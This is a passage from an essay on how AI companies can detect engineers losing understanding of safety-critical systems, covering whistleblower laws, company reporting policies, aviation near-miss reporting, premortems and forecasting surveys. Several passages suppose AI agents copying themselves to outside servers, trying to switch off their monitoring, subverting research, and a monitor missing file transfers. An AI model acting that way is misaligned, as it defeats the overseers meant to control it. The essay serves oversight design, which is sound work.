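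They also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a colleague with doubts may decide not to risk raising them. SB 53 partly addresses this problem. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

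The word "specific" causes the same difficulty in California, in New York and in Grassley's bill, because it suits an engineer who can name a defect better than one who can only say what she doesn't understand. She can partly overcome this by stating what depends on that understanding. For example, "We can't explain what the monitor misses" is vague, but it becomes much more specific if she adds that the monitor is the only thing stopping the company's AI agents from copying themselves to outside servers.

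### What company policies cover

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than any of these laws. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include gaps in alignment and emerging risks from new abilities. They can go to the compliance team, use an anonymous line, or approach an outside authority without telling the company first.

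None of the examples mentions failing to understand a model, but someone who thought that harm might result could report it. The procedure may even suit such reports. Its stated goal is to find out whether the right people are making a safety decision with enough information, and an admission that engineers no longer understand the model means that this isn't happening. But OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct, and the policy specifies that the safety process is not "a formal investigation". OpenAI normally promises an update within 30 days on a misconduct report, but sets no deadline for safety concerns. The compliance team consults experts about a safety concern, may pass it to senior leaders or a board committee, and tells the person who raised it when the team has finished.

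The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a campaign group that Koch founded, judged this policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). Anthropic has published a narrower one. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public, according to AIWI. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for staff, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. A warning such as "We no longer understand this" would most naturally go to the forum, but Anthropic describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous.

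| Rule or policy | Who may report | What they may report | Does "we no longer understand this" count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; any employee for breaches | Specific danger of a catastrophe; breaches of the law | Only if it points to such a danger or breach |
| New York employment law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific public danger | Only with a specific danger |
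| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers, applicants, former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | Only as a sign of a breach |
| Grassley's bill (not law) | Employees | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific danger | Only with a specific danger |
| OpenAI's policy | Anyone working for the company | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Yes, if harm might follow |
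| Anthropic's published policy | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Suspected breaches of its scaling policy | Only as a sign of a breach |

Outside reviewers have not asked about understanding either. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) gave companies a list of five kinds of concern that a reporting policy might cover. The closest to a loss of understanding was a credible safety concern that does not involve breaking a specific rule.

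A good written policy also helps only if staff use it, and AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. All these channels rely on people being worried enough to use them, so they miss engineers who have only mild doubts or who should be worried but aren't.

### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation has been collecting milder doubts for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

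The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report near misses and confusing situations. The FAA can punish pilots and NASA can't, so the FAA had NASA run the system. NASA's analysts read each report and remove the names before adding it to a public database. Pilots also have a reason to report, because the FAA will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. It makes no such promise about crimes or accidents.

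The system has received about two million reports, and NASA has used them to issue many safety alerts. No controlled evidence shows how many accidents this prevented. NASA warns that because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how common a problem is.

ASRS also received one of the clearest admissions about the 737 MAX. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash had revealed that MCAS existed, a MAX captain wrote that pilots were still unsure what systems the aircraft had and how they could fail, and added, "I am left to wonder: what else don't I know?" The second crash came four months later. A reporting system can record such a warning and still change nothing if nobody is required to respond to it.

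An AI company could adapt the method to its own near misses, such as an agent that tried to switch off its monitoring and failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging every attempt by an AI system to subvert a company's research, including those that staff prevented. Each entry would record how people noticed the attempt, how serious it was and why it happened. If staff could enter "we don't know" as the cause, the log would gradually collect dated admissions, each about a particular system. An outside body could hold the entries, as NASA does for the FAA and as the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted.

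### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports will probably rise after managers introduce such a log, but evidence from company hotlines suggests that this need not mean things are getting worse. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined records of internal reports at American public companies, obtained from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Over three years, hotline use one standard deviation above average was associated with about 7% fewer suits and 20% less in settlements.

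The number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and how willing people are to mention them. Suppose a company has 100 problems and its staff report one in ten, which makes 10 reports. After the company starts answering reports, the number of problems falls to 80, but staff now report one in four. That makes 20 reports, twice as many as before, even though there are fewer problems.

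Stubben and Welch could not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid trouble. Most hotline reports also concern personnel matters and suspected misconduct rather than engineers' doubts. But AI companies use the same sort of system (Anthropic's anonymous channel runs on NAVEX), and companies in the study with more written complaints fared better in court. That finding bears on their lawyers' likely objection to written doubts, which can end up in court, much as Boeing's e-mails ended up before Congress. Recording what the company did about each doubt should help too, since an answered warning looks much better to a jury than an unanswered one.

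### Premortems

Reporting systems depend on people noticing problems, and a premortem is meant to make them look for some. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Everyone silently writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out until they have covered them all. Because the exercise asks for criticism, it gives people who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan a chance to do so. This might have helped on the night before Challenger's launch, when a manager asked whether anyone disagreed and nobody spoke.

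The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues. That study examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, but not whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident at first, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have failed.

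A premortem takes about an hour, and an AI team could adapt it to look for gaps in its understanding: "It is three months after release. The model has done something serious, and after a week we still can't explain it. What had we stopped understanding?" The answers would give the team a useful list of things to check but not a good forecast, because the exercise assumes failure and will produce answers for a sound model as readily as for a dangerous one.

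### Repeated surveys and tests of understanding

A forecast has to be a number so that anyone can score it. Feynman's engineers wrote theirs on slips of paper before anyone spoke, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows why the scale should run from 0 to 100% instead of having "under 50%" as its lowest option. Asking the question repeatedly is just as important, because a rise from 5% to 30% is informative even if both figures are badly wrong.

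Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys highly feasible and recommend running them regularly. They expect the main difficulties to be response rates and survey fatigue, and they warn that self-reported productivity may not match output. They define oversight of AI research as both understanding and controlling the process, and they worry that researchers could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Yet their sample questions for staff cover speed, hours saved and changing tasks, not whether people still understand what they are responsible for.

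Asking engineers how well they understand a system would not be enough, because people overrate their understanding until they have to use it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had students rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Oertel's programmers, who mostly rated their understanding highly, may have overrated it too.

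In the October 2026 review of cognitive debt, one practitioner proposed an audit in which two engineers must each explain a file. They should do this separately, because two people working together can easily agree on the same wrong explanation. A stricter version would ask each engineer to predict what the component will do with an input it has not received before, and then run it. Prediction is also a fairer test for trained models, because nobody can fully explain their answers. If a team correctly predicted 80% of one model's responses to new situations but only 60% of its successor's, it would have measured a loss of understanding that its members might not have noticed. The situations would need to be equally hard for both models.

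### A worked example

The methods work better together than alone. Suppose an AI company has 60 components that matter for safety, such as its test suites, training pipelines and the software that monitors its AI agents. A small safety office, which reports to a committee of the board and not to the head of research, sends each engineer a short form every quarter and before every major release. It asks about each component she works on:

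1. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that in the next three months it will do something important that your team can't explain within two working days?
2. What is the chance that it will contribute to a serious incident in that time?
3. What could you explain about it last quarter that you can't explain now?

The company defines a serious incident in writing beforehand. An outside firm holds the raw answers and passes on only medians for groups of at least five people, along with written comments with identifying details removed. This protects staff against retaliation better than a promise would, although colleagues in a small team may still recognise someone's wording.

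A review starts automatically if the median answer to the first question rises by 15 percentage points in a quarter, or if two people independently name the same thing in answer to the third. The first trigger is a rise rather than a fixed level because the median may be high for every component that contains a trained model.

In March, the eight engineers who run the agent monitor give a median estimate of 10%. In June the median is 30%, and two of them write that since an update they can't tell why the monitor no longer flags certain file transfers. Within two working days, two engineers separately explain how the monitor handled five cases picked at random from the previous week. Their explanations agree on three cases and contradict each other on two.

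That result lets the head of the safety office halt work. She suspends the agents' access to the systems where the transfers took place but leaves the monitor on, because switching it off would make matters worse. Any engineer on duty can do the same for 72 hours without permission. The head of research may appeal to the board's committee, but to win he must either explain the two cases or sign a statement accepting the risk of continuing without an explanation. Nobody has to prove that the monitor will fail, which is the kind of proof Thiokol's engineers in effect had to give about the booster.

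After a year, two readers who have not seen the survey answers assign each serious incident in the company's log to a component. Sixty components over four quarters give 240 cases.

| | Serious incident | No serious incident | Total | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey triggered a review | 6 | 24 | 30 | 20% |
| No review triggered | 6 | 204 | 210 | 2.9% |
| All | 12 | 228 | 240 | 5% |

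The survey triggered a review before half of the incidents and in 10.5% of the other cases, a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. With only 12 incidents, the true share of incidents preceded by a review could plausibly be from 21% to 79%, so one company would need several years of data, or several companies would have to pool theirs. The first question produces results faster because unexplained behaviour should be much more common than serious incidents.

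As with nurses' warnings, a repair may have prevented an incident in some of the 24 cases counted as false alarms. The safety office therefore also runs the same two-engineer check on 30 randomly chosen components in quarters when the survey raised no concern about them. If the engineers fail to explain 15 of the 30 components that triggered a review and 3 of the 30 that did not, the survey has identified components that people understand less well, whether or not those components later had incidents.

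The random checks also reveal problems that staff have stopped noticing. If engineers can't explain one in ten of the 210 quiet cases, the survey missed about 21, more than the 15 it found. Signs of doubt in people's behaviour, like those CONCERN takes from nurses' records, might reveal some of them. For example, a team that now runs the same test three times before trusting the result may not have thought to mention this on a form.

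Some engineers will answer strategically. One who wants her model released on time may write 5% when she believes 30%, and one who wants more staff may write 60%. The company can discourage this by showing each person her own Brier score, which is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Someone who believes the chance is 30% gets the lowest expected score by writing 30%. But the score influences her only if she cares about it more than about the release date. Tying pay to the score would be unwise, because she could then profit from an incident that she had forecast and might have prevented.

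Alarm fatigue is easier to plan for. Thirty reviews a year is seven or eight a quarter, and if each takes two engineers a day, the year's reviews take 60 days of engineer time. If the trigger started producing 40 reviews a quarter, engineers would soon be signing them off unread. The safety office should then raise the threshold openly and record which reviews it no longer does, so that it can check later whether any of them mattered. If the likelihood ratio is still close to 1 after several years, and the random checks show that engineers understand the components that didn't trigger reviews no better than the ones that did, the company should drop the survey and spend the time on more random checks.
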